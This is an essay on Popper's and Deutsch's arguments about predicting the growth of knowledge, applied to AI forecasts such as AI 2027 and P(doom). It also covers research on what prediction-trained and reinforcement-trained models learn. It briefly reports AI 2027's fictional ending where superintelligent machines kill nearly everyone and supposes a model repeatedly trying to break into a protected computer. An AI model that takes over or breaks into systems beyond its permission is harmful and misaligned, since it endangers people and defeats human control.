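After nuclear weapons and the contraceptive pill, few people would dispute Popper's first step, that the growth of knowledge affects history. An essay in Mises Wire treats the second step, that this growth cannot be predicted, as the key one. Popper defended it with an argument about self-prediction. Suppose that on Monday a machine sets out to calculate what it will discover on Friday. If it finishes on Monday, it has already made the discovery, and if it needs until Friday, it has not predicted anything. Popper thought the same was true of a scientist and of a whole society of scientists who share their results. VoegelinView's *Artificial Super Intelligence and the AI Apocalypse*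 uses this reasoning against forecasts of superintelligence, arguing that anyone who could predict an invention would in effect have invented it.

Popper thought some predictions about society were possible despite this argument. For example, an economist can predict that a tariff on food will raise the cost of living. The argument excludes historical predictions only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome, so how strongly it counts against a forecast about AI depends on how much that forecast relies on ideas nobody has had yet.

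He also warned against treating a trend as a law. Scientists can test a law on many cases, but history happens once, and a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, he says the most careful observation of one caterpillar will not help anyone predict its transformation into a butterfly. The development of AI is also a single process, and many forecasts about it extend past trends.

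### Prediction and prophecy

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch reserves the word "prediction" for conclusions about the future that follow from good explanations, and uses "prophecy" for claims to know what nobody can know yet. An astronomer who gives the date of an eclipse is making a prediction. Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the twenty-first century, which Deutsch considers prophecy.

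Deutsch compares Rees's estimate with Russian roulette. The player cannot tell what will happen when he pulls the trigger, but he knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Nobody knows the possible outcomes for civilisation, because the knowledge that will shape them does not exist yet, so nobody can assign them probabilities. Deutsch is applying to events the same complaint he makes about Bayes' rule and new hypotheses.

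Deutsch also holds that theories have no probabilities. In *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, a LessWrong discussion of one of his talks, a commenter he had mentored explains that probability applies to physical events. A critical rationalist forced to give a number for a belief might say zero, while insisting that the question was confused.

Some critics conclude that a stated probability of AI catastrophe is meaningless. This objection depends on Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge, and someone could accept it while believing that theories have probabilities. A catastrophe is an event, not a theory, and Deutsch accepts probabilities for events such as the fall of a die. But he can argue that those probabilities come from an explanation of how dice behave, and that no such explanation covers what people will invent.

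### Brett Hall on *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the most detailed forecast that Popperians have attacked. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story about a fictional company. In March 2027 the company has AI systems that program better than any person, and these speed up its research so much that it has superintelligent machines by the end of the year. In one ending the machines kill nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down and keeps control.

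Deutsch's colleague Brett Hall criticised *AI 2027* in a series of videos and in a talk at RatFest, a conference for critical rationalists. In his notes for the talk, Hall (2025) writes that people assume AI will create knowledge by some version of Bayesian reasoning. He finds this misconception throughout *AI 2027*, in Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and among the "accelerationists" who want AI to advance faster. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, which borrows from Hall, adds Popper's argument and concludes that forecasts of this kind are impossible in principle, however mathematical they look.

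The charge of Bayesianism mostly doesn't apply to the scenario's first half. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, discusses the basis for that half in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview whose topics include the growth of time horizons and effective compute. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A forecaster can extend both trends without a theory of how a machine has ideas. This is induction, so Popper's warning about trends applies, but part of the growth comes from chips and buildings that companies have already ordered.

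The scenario does include some discoveries. In one, a model keeps its intermediate thoughts as numbers instead of written words, and in another, engineers train a model on the results of its own longer thinking. Researchers had published versions of both ideas before 2025, so the forecast was that known ideas would start to work well. Popper's argument does not rule out that kind of forecast, because it applies to ideas nobody has thought of yet.

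The second half of the scenario, from superhuman programmers to superintelligence, is more vulnerable to Popper's argument because it requires machines to have ideas that no person has had, at a rate the forecasters can only guess. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) raises a similar doubt without using Popper. He argues that those who predict rapid self-improvement have not supported their assumptions about growth well enough. This seems a better objection than Hall's, which is an objection in principle that no evidence could answer, because Thorstad's could be answered with evidence about growth.

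### The dispute over P(doom)

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person assigns to AI destroying humanity or reducing it to ruins. Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur who has feared this since he read Yudkowsky in 2007, asks his podcast guests for their P(doom). In November 2024 he asked Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host a podcast influenced by Popper and have backgrounds in machine learning and statistics. The conversation, Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful* (2024), was the first of two planned debates.

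Chugg would not give a number, saying that it would vary wildly from day to day and that he would be unwilling to defend it or bet on it. Masrani put fear of superintelligence in the same category as fear of the Mayan apocalypse, though he worries about autonomous weapons and face recognition.

Their main target was *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates the total risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. He puts the risk from AI at about one in ten and the risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million. Chugg pointed out that scientists have counts of asteroids and physical explanations of how they move, but nothing similar for the politics of nuclear war or for AI. Masrani thinks that calling both kinds of number "probability" misleads people into comparing a measurement with a hunch. He doesn't object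 to people rating the strength of a belief from 1 to 10, as long as they don't call the rating a probability.

Chugg added that the number contributes nothing to the discussion. If Shapira put the probability of a nuclear war at one in ten and an expert on geopolitics put it at one in fifty, they would ask each other for reasons and discuss weapons, alliances and incentives. One of them might change his mind. Chugg would have them stop there, without announcing a new number.

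Shapira asked whether it was crazy to claim that a nuclear war this century is more than ten times as likely as the impact of a large asteroid. He didn't get a direct answer, but the claim is hard to dismiss as meaningless. Suppose two tickets offer the same prize. One pays if there is a nuclear war this century, and the other pays if someone draws the single red ball from an urn of a million. Nearly everyone would take the first ticket. If the organisers kept adding red balls, most people would eventually switch, and the share of red balls at that point is a rough probability for the war.

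Bayesians often cite a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which shows that degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability if they meet certain conditions. Masrani answers that he does not accept one of these conditions, that a single number can represent each belief. He is entitled to reject it, and the theorem then gives him no reason to accept its conclusion. But the ticket-holder who would switch somewhere between ten thousand and two hundred thousand red balls has still told us something about her belief, because her whole range, though wide, is far above one in a million.

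Shapira also appealed to forecasters' scores on prediction markets. A common rule penalises each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that one of ten events happens. A forecaster who gave each a probability of 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.09. The average is 0.25 for a forecaster who gave each 0.5, and 0.1 for one who gave each 0. Over many questions, such scores show whose hunches carry information.

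They are less useful for P(doom). If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be around to score it, and a good record on elections may not carry over to machines that nobody has built. In response to the claim that the future is unpredictable, a reader of *Is P(Doom) Meaningful* wrote that it depends on "whether it's near or far", which seems about right. Ord's one in ten summarises one careful person's judgement and is not a measurement. It does show that he finds the danger from AI much more serious than the danger from asteroids, and his reasons are open to criticism.

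### Forecasting a rate without knowing the discoveries

Popper's argument about Monday and Friday shows that nobody can state a discovery before making it, but it doesn't rule out predicting how fast discoveries will come. In 1965 the American engineer Gordon Moore projected that the number of components on a computer chip would double every year for a decade, from about 60 to about 65,000. The projection was roughly right, even though he could not have described the inventions it required. The effects of an idea can also be easier to predict than the idea itself, just as Deep Blue's wins were easier to predict than its moves.

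Popper was still right that a trend can end. In 1975 Moore himself slowed his projection to a doubling every two years. Processor clock speeds rose about as impressively until around 2005, then almost stopped because faster chips became too hot. Engineers could foresee this from their understanding of how chips lose heat, but not from the graph alone. This supports Deutsch's view that a prediction is only as good as the explanation behind it, but it also shows that progress can be explained.

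In early 2025 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. At that rate, the horizon would have reached a little over three hours by February 2026. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. Estimates for such long tasks are rough, but the extrapolation was probably too low by a factor of three or four. Still, someone who refused to extrapolate would have had no reason to expect even a three-hour horizon.

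### Precaution and confidence

A catastrophe can be worth guarding against even if nobody can say how likely it is. In *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, Popperians discuss how to act when two incompatible theories have both survived criticism. One suggests choosing the theory that "does less damage if wrong". Applied to AI, that rule favours caution, since unnecessary safeguards usually do less damage than an uncontrolled superintelligence.

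Deutsch would resist this. He calls the policy of avoiding everything not known to be safe "blind pessimism", because it also delays knowledge that could protect people from other dangers. The mere possibility of harm is also too weak a reason to act, since nobody has ruled out endless other arbitrary threats. So the case for AI risk has to explain how the harm would happen. Bostrom and Cohen offer such explanations. A Popperian can criticise their premises one at a time, but the argument that the future is unknowable is not a criticism of any of them.

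Probabilities are also useful for choosing safeguards. Suppose that a safeguard gives up 1 per cent of everything people value about the future and reduces the risk of losing all of it by a tenth. It is worth adopting only if the risk is above 10 per cent. A second safeguard that gives up 2 per cent for the same reduction is worthwhile only if the risk is above 20 per cent. A government that adopted the second and rejected the first would be making a mistake whatever the risk was. Masrani and Chugg can avoid this mistake without estimating the risk, by comparing the two safeguards directly, but with dozens of policies against several dangers, rough probabilities are the easiest way to keep the choices consistent.

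Popper's argument applies equally to people who are sure that AGI is far away, since expecting no breakthrough can be as wrong as expecting the wrong one. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost at once. Nine years later a reactor was running in Chicago. Rutherford had no good explanation of why the obstacles would last, because the idea that removed them didn't exist when he spoke.

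If Deutsch is right that AGI may need only one more idea, then by his own view of knowledge he cannot predict whether someone will have it next year or in 2300. He says he sees no sign of anyone being close, which is consistent with that view as long as readers don't take it as reassurance. Some of his followers are less careful. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* calls forecasting the growth of knowledge logically impossible, then lists predictions about progress, including that AI will not cause long-term unemployment.

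### The record of AI forecasts

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but that progress on the quantities it had forecast was running at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had AI systems scoring 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025, and the best models that summer scored about 75. If the pace stayed at 65 per cent, the superhuman programmers forecast for March 2027 would arrive about a year late. A Popperian can fairly say that the scenario has not yet reached the part that depends on new ideas, so this record doesn't test Popper's argument where it is strongest.

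Some company heads also forecast faster progress than occurred. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90 per cent of all software code by the end of that year, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year*. Its host noted in January that this had not happened. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's own code in May 2026. This figure is self-reported and covers only one company, which sells the tool, so it doesn't make the prediction about all code correct, but it suggests that Amodei was wrong more about the speed of the change than about its direction.

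AI has advanced more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario, but panels of experts have tended to underestimate its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). In its 2022 tournament, the median date for an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among specialists. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

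Current forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast in late July 2026 was August 2028 for a "weakly general" system that passes a fixed set of tests, and October 2032 for a more demanding one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the institute asked about a system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. None of these questions is about AGI in Deutsch's sense, and nobody could score a forecast of that without a test for it.

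Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, not about the machines. This would explain why people who see the same benchmark results forecast such different dates. But some of the disagreement does concern the machines. Wiblin (2026), in a podcast recorded in July, counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. AI systems do well on tasks with clear instructions and a checkable answer, but much worse at running a real café, with its staff, suppliers and paperwork. Researchers can measure whether that gap is closing without knowing what anyone will discover next.

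## What models trained to predict have learned, 2020 to 2026

For most of its history, the dispute over prediction and explanation had no machine that could test it. Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, and ID3 could only combine the columns of the table it was given. Large language models are a better test because engineers trained the early ones only to predict the next piece of a text, and researchers could then find out what else the models had learned.

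### Next-token prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program compares these probabilities with the token that does come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a penalty called the loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

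Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and *p*_θ is the probability the model assigned to that token given the tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of 1/4 adds 2 bits to the sum, and one assigned 1/2 adds 1 bit.

This is Solomonoff's problem of continuing a sequence, with one network's adjustable numbers in place of all possible programs. A compression program that uses the model's probabilities can store a text in about as many bits as the model's total loss on that text. Better prediction therefore means a shorter description, not counting the bits needed to store the model.

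Rathmanner and Hutter had suggested that intelligence might be the best induction combined with the best choice of actions, and language models seemed to be a direct test of the induction part. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. It hadn't been trained specifically to translate or add, but it could do some of both after reading a few examples. It got two-digit additions right almost every time and five-digit ones about one time in ten. People who see intelligence as induction could point out that the model had learned arithmetic from text. Those who see it as explanation could answer that a child who understands how to carry a digit doesn't fail so badly when the numbers get longer. Later models handle long sums much better.

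### What good prediction would require

In a public conversation in March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, argued that predicting text well requires understanding what it is about. He gave the example of a detective story with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective announces that he will reveal who committed the crime, and the next word is the name. Sutskever argued that a model has to understand the story to predict that word.

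Training a model to predict a detective novel rewards it for solving the mystery, but only slightly. With four equally plausible suspects, a model that gives each the same probability has a loss of 2 bits on the culprit's name. A model that has worked out the answer and gives it a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.15 bits. Over a book of 100,000 tokens, the saving is less than 0.00002 bits per token. A model can also get part of that saving without solving the mystery, for instance by learning that the culprit is seldom the first person the police arrest. But a model that could follow motives and alibis would also predict many other texts better, including court reports and accounts of family quarrels.

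Yudkowsky argued in a 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's author chose 37 and 43, multiplied them and wrote "1,591, 37, 43" in a few seconds. A model that reads from left to right gets 1,591 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Yudkowsky's point was that the prediction task can require more than human ability, though he did not expect language models to factor the products of large primes. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper only have to report what happened in the laboratory, while a model has to predict it.

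Both arguments are hard to fault as claims about what a very low loss would require, but they do not show that training will produce the required abilities. A network can lower its loss by learning thousands of small regularities, and stop improving long before further improvement would require solving a murder.

### Predicting explanations and creating them

Popperians reply that predicting explanations is different from creating them. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, points out that astronomers can say the sun will die even though nobody has seen it happen. They deduce this from a theory of how stars work, not from a record of sunrises. On this view, a trained network gives scientists one more phenomenon to explain, and it is unsurprising that language models invent facts, since their training rewards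 plausible text.

*Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy* (Velthoven and Marcus, 2024) argues that generative models are trained to produce samples that resemble their training data, whereas a new theory may resemble nothing that came before. Einstein's general relativity, for example, replaced Newton's force of gravity with curved space-time. Velthoven and Marcus accept that someone can prompt a model to write a story nobody has written, but they say that the person does the creative work by criticising the drafts. They add that even if a model printed an explanation, a human would still have to recognise it as one.

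Language models are trained to predict text, but that aim does not exclude new ideas. A model trained on everything written before 1915 and then scored on the physics journals of the next two years would have had a lower loss if it had thought of general relativity. No token in its training data would have rewarded that particular idea, so the idea would have had to come from some more general ability. The dispute is over whether training can produce such an ability, and the aim of training does not settle it.

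The point about recognition is weaker. Semmelweis's account of childbed fever was an explanation before most of his colleagues accepted it. Velthoven and Marcus could answer that Semmelweis recognised it himself. But then they require only that someone or something can tell good ideas from bad ones, and they have not shown that only a human can.

In 2020 Elton made the bolder claim that some extrapolation beyond the training data "will always be out of reach to deep learning", the method of training large networks. One example was a system that played the video game Breakout better than people but failed when researchers moved the paddle 3 per cent higher.

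### Othello

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Players take turns placing a disc and flipping any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. The lists gave only the squares the players chose, without the rules, the board or the colours of the discs. The model learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

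To find out how, Li's team trained a small separate network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe succeeded. To test whether the model used this information, the team altered the internal activity until the probe read a different board, for instance with one disc changed from black to white. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board.

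This is good evidence that training on prediction can produce more than a table of which moves tend to follow which. The model learned to represent a board and use it, though its training data never included one. Like many explanations, the board also accounts for the moves by something that is not in the data. But the model's representation of the board was less complete than these results suggested.

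Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested models by training them on new tasks. They took a model trained on Othello moves and trained it a little further on 100 examples of an arbitrary rule that depended only on the board position. They repeated this with 100 such rules. A model that bases its answers on the board position should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and often different answers for different positions.

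Vafa and colleagues scored their Othello model on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while a network with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model's first choice of move was still legal 99.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers adapted a model to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but one with exactly the same legal moves as the real board. It seemed to have recovered only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

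They also trained networks to identify which player had more discs on the board, and this result was more favourable to the predictive model. A network that started from scratch was right 75 per cent of the time, and one that had first learned to predict moves was right 96 per cent. So learning to predict moves had taught the network something about the board that helped it answer this question, although not enough for it to handle arbitrary rules well.

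### Orbits and forces

The main experiment by Vafa and colleagues repeated the step in physics from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's law of gravity. Kepler's ellipses let astronomers predict the positions of the planets. Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet, proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. His law also covers tides and cannonballs, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

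(Where prediction ends and explanation begins depends on the comparison. In 1801 Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out where the asteroid Ceres would reappear after the Italian astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi had lost it in the sun's glare. Habaraduwa treats Gauss as the one who merely predicted and Kepler, whose laws Gauss used, as the one who explained.)

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next position. Even for solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, using the true forces at 1 per cent of the points in the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions of the forces at the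 other points were poor.

In a larger test, the researchers used 10,000 solar systems. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network could not have learned the masses from the positions alone. The researchers therefore gave it two true forces from each test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They then used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's answers. Searches on five samples produced five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a number that varied with the planet's mass. When the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its answers found Newton's law all five times.

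They also tested three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The instructions said that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models can state Newton's law when asked, so the failure was in not trying it here. Popperians would expect this kind of failure, but the test was small and the models are now more than a year old.

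Two groups challenged the orbit study in February 2026. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed its result to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. To an untrained network, neighbouring intervals are no more related than two random words. Even after training, the network's internal map of space was rough, with an *R*² of 0.86, so it could not measure distances and therefore could not find a law that depends on them.

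Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so it would learn to correct small errors. What it learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, it represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. With only the last two, it represented the force with an *R*² of 0.999. This makes sense because two successive positions give a planet's location and velocity, and to predict the next position the network has to calculate how the sun's pull changes that velocity. With 100 positions, it can predict the next one by fitting a curve to the orbit and extending it.

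This answers the claim that a general-purpose network cannot learn to represent Newton's forces. But it also gives the Popperians a better argument than the original study did, because the network that fitted ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their errors would have kept that one and discarded the one that represented Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues got the forces by restricting the network to two positions, a number they chose because they knew the form of Newton's laws. They fairly describe the restriction as a general assumption that the future depends on the present state and not on a long history, but people supplied that assumption. They also acknowledge that they had to know what to look for inside the network, which does not output a law.

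In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argued that the further training had destroyed the knowledge it was meant to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and trained only a simple probe to read the force from its internal activity. On 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A probe that read the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network had done part of the calculation. This time, a search for a formula found an inverse-square term in the distance, plus a remainder that does not belong in Newton's law. Further training of the whole network lowered the correlation to 0.05.

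They traced the damage to the narrow data used in the further training, where every planet orbited a star of the same mass. The network could reduce its errors on these data while losing information about speed and distance. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, but the star's mass varied in the larger test, which produced the five wrong laws. Internò and colleagues also chose which layer of the network to read based on its results on the same 50 sets, which probably inflates the figure of 0.91.

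Their simulations of exploding stars showed the opposite error. The networks predicted badly, and the simple probe found almost nothing, with a correlation of about 0.2 at best. Further training raised the correlation to 0.71, so a researcher who used that method would have credited the network with knowledge it gained only during that training. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring what machines understand. The article describes a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for signs of when to stop tapping.

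A probe shows that someone who already knows the forces can find them in the network. This is weaker evidence than the Othello result, where changing the network's internal representation of the board changed its moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network would use Newton's law when trained on a new task, and the rebuttals do not show that it would. If brief fine-tuning on forces can make a network lose information about distance, the network has not learned the law as a physicist has.

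Larger networks trained on physics have similar limits. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compares five network designs on eight kinds of physical system under 25 test conditions. Bigger networks, prior training and more complex data helped in some conditions, but none reliably made predictions accurate outside the range of the training data.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

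By then the leading language models were no longer trained only to predict. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 drew wide attention to a further stage of training, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. Developers start with a base model, trained by next-token prediction, and give it problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass certain tests. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the program returns a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable.

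Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right. If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average reward is 0.25. One common training method makes each correct attempt more likely, in proportion to how far its reward is above the average (0.75), and each wrong attempt less likely, in proportion to how far its reward is below the average (0.25). If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

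Training a model with rewards from a checking program is trial and the elimination of error, which Popper thought was the only way anyone learns. The reward can go to reasoning that appears nowhere in the training data, so the complaint that a model merely learns to resemble its data no longer applies in the same way. But a Popperian would notice that people choose the problems and write the tests, so the model does not have to invent the criticism it faces. They would also notice that the program checks only the final answer, so a bad argument that reaches the right number gets the full reward.

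### Creating abilities or selecting answers

Reinforcement learning might share the limit that Deutsch found in Bayes' rule. It might only increase how often a model gives answers that it could already give occasionally.

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* at each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

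$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt, so its pass@1 is 5 per cent. After further training, the model always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 60 per cent however many attempts it gets. The base model matches that score with 18 attempts per problem, and with 128 it solves 99.9 per cent. In this example, training makes the model much more reliable on most of the problems but unable to solve the other 40 per cent, which it could solve before if given enough attempts.

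*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version did in 128 attempts. Another trained model started nearly 30 per cent ahead of its base model but fell behind as *k* increased.

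Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind a base model's rarest successes on 25 school mathematics problems. For 24 of them, they found at least one correct answer with sound reasoning, so lucky guesses do not explain most of these successes. They also calculated how likely the base models were to produce the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already have written them. Six training methods gave similar results. However, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did let the model solve problems it could not solve before.

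These results favour Deutsch, at least for the training that Yue and colleagues examined. They also suggest a mechanism: in evolution, selection reduces variety unless mutation restores it. This kind of reinforcement learning also selects strongly, but its only source of variety is the model's own attempts, which become more alike as training goes on.

Other researchers have found that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. *ProRL* (2025), from the chip maker Nvidia, reports training a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability,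 gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. In three families of models, the trained models scored higher than their base models, both with one attempt and with 256.

The second result is harder to interpret because the new reasoning came from the teacher, as it does in distillation. The experiment therefore does not show that trial and error created it. The Nvidia result more directly challenges Yue and colleagues, who limit their conclusion to current methods and call for training with more exploration. They also mention the programs that taught themselves the board game Go and found strategies no human had taught them. So reinforcement learning can produce new methods, but it is unclear how far it does so when it starts from a language model and a list of problems with known answers.

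Yue and colleagues acknowledge a limit of this measure. With an astronomical number of attempts, a program that picked tokens at random would write every correct solution. Suppose a base model has one chance in a million of finding a certain proof, and training raises this to one in two. In 1,024 attempts the base model would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance, so the proof would almost certainly count as a new ability under pass@1,024. With ten million attempts, it would count as an old one. Solomonoff's list of every computable theory raised the same problem. Whether a machine has created an idea or selected it therefore depends partly on how long the search would have taken without the training.

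The distinction matters less for AI risk where success is easy to check. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into a protected computer on each independent attempt. If it can make 300 attempts and can tell when one has worked, it has a 95 per cent chance of getting in, even if its base model already knew the method.

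## Machines that guess and test, and whether they explain, 2023 to 2026

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes the numbers inside a language model. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also built systems that leave the model unchanged. These systems use the model to propose many ideas, test each one, and store the best in a database for the model to build on later. This is close to what Popper thought scientists do. But scientists also choose their problems and devise their tests, and people still do much of that work for the machines.

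### FunSearch and a grid of points

Google DeepMind (2023) announced FunSearch in December 2023 and claimed the first discoveries on open mathematical problems made with a large language model. One of the problems is to choose as many points as possible from a grid, with no three on a line. The two-dimensional grid has three rows of three points, and its lines can run off one edge and return at the opposite one. The maximum is four of its nine points. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, and nobody knows the maximum.

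*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes FunSearch, a system in which people wrote most of a program and a language model wrote one function. The program builds a set of points with no three in a line. It goes through the points in an order set by the function and adds each one unless it would complete a line with two already chosen. In eight dimensions, taking the points in numerical order produces a set of 256, and mathematicians had found a set of 496 by other means. FunSearch repeatedly prompted the model for new versions of the function, ran them, and included some of the best in the next prompt, until one version produced a set of 512.

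People chose this problem and wrote the test, which counts the points and checks for lines. FunSearch kept separate populations of functions so that one early success could not displace all the other ideas. This is a remedy for the loss of variety that reinforcement learning tends to cause.

### One round of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, the May 2025 successor to FunSearch, can change hundreds of lines of code, up from 10 or 20. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) illustrate one round with a program that trains a network to classify images. Before the first round, an engineer writes a working version, marks the parts that may change and supplies a function that scores any new version.

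AlphaEvolve then picks a program from its database, in this case one that labels 86.2 per cent of the images correctly. It creates a prompt containing this program, an earlier version that labelled 79.6 per cent correctly, both scores and a request for a new idea. The language model generates text saying that the network has only three blocks of layers and could learn more complex features with more. It also generates edits that increase the number of blocks to six and add a training method that keeps the network's numbers small. AlphaEvolve makes these edits and runs the engineer's function, which trains the new network and scores it. AlphaEvolve then stores the new program and its score in the database. If the program does well, it can be the starting point for a later round.

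The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. The saving compounds for larger tables, because one can divide a table into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, divide each block the same way, and so on. For tables with 1,024 rows and columns, the new method takes about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems where the goal is to find a mathematical object with some record-breaking property. It beat the best known answer on about 20 per cent of them and matched it on about 75 per cent, though many of the answers it matched were probably already the best possible.

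A Popperian can accept that AlphaEvolve creates knowledge. Deutsch thinks natural selection does too, since a bird's wing embodies knowledge about air even though nothing in its evolution explained flight. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying tables of numbers is new and useful, but it is a set of steps that doesn't explain why 48 multiplications are enough or show whether 47 would be. It is also very hard to vary, since changing almost any number in it would produce wrong answers. So something can be hard to vary without being an explanation, and Deutsch's criterion is useful only for comparing things that people already regard as explanations.

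The language model's output includes reasons for its proposals, as it did for the extra blocks, but the engineer's function scores only the program. If a change works for a reason other than the one given, both the change and the mistaken reason survive.

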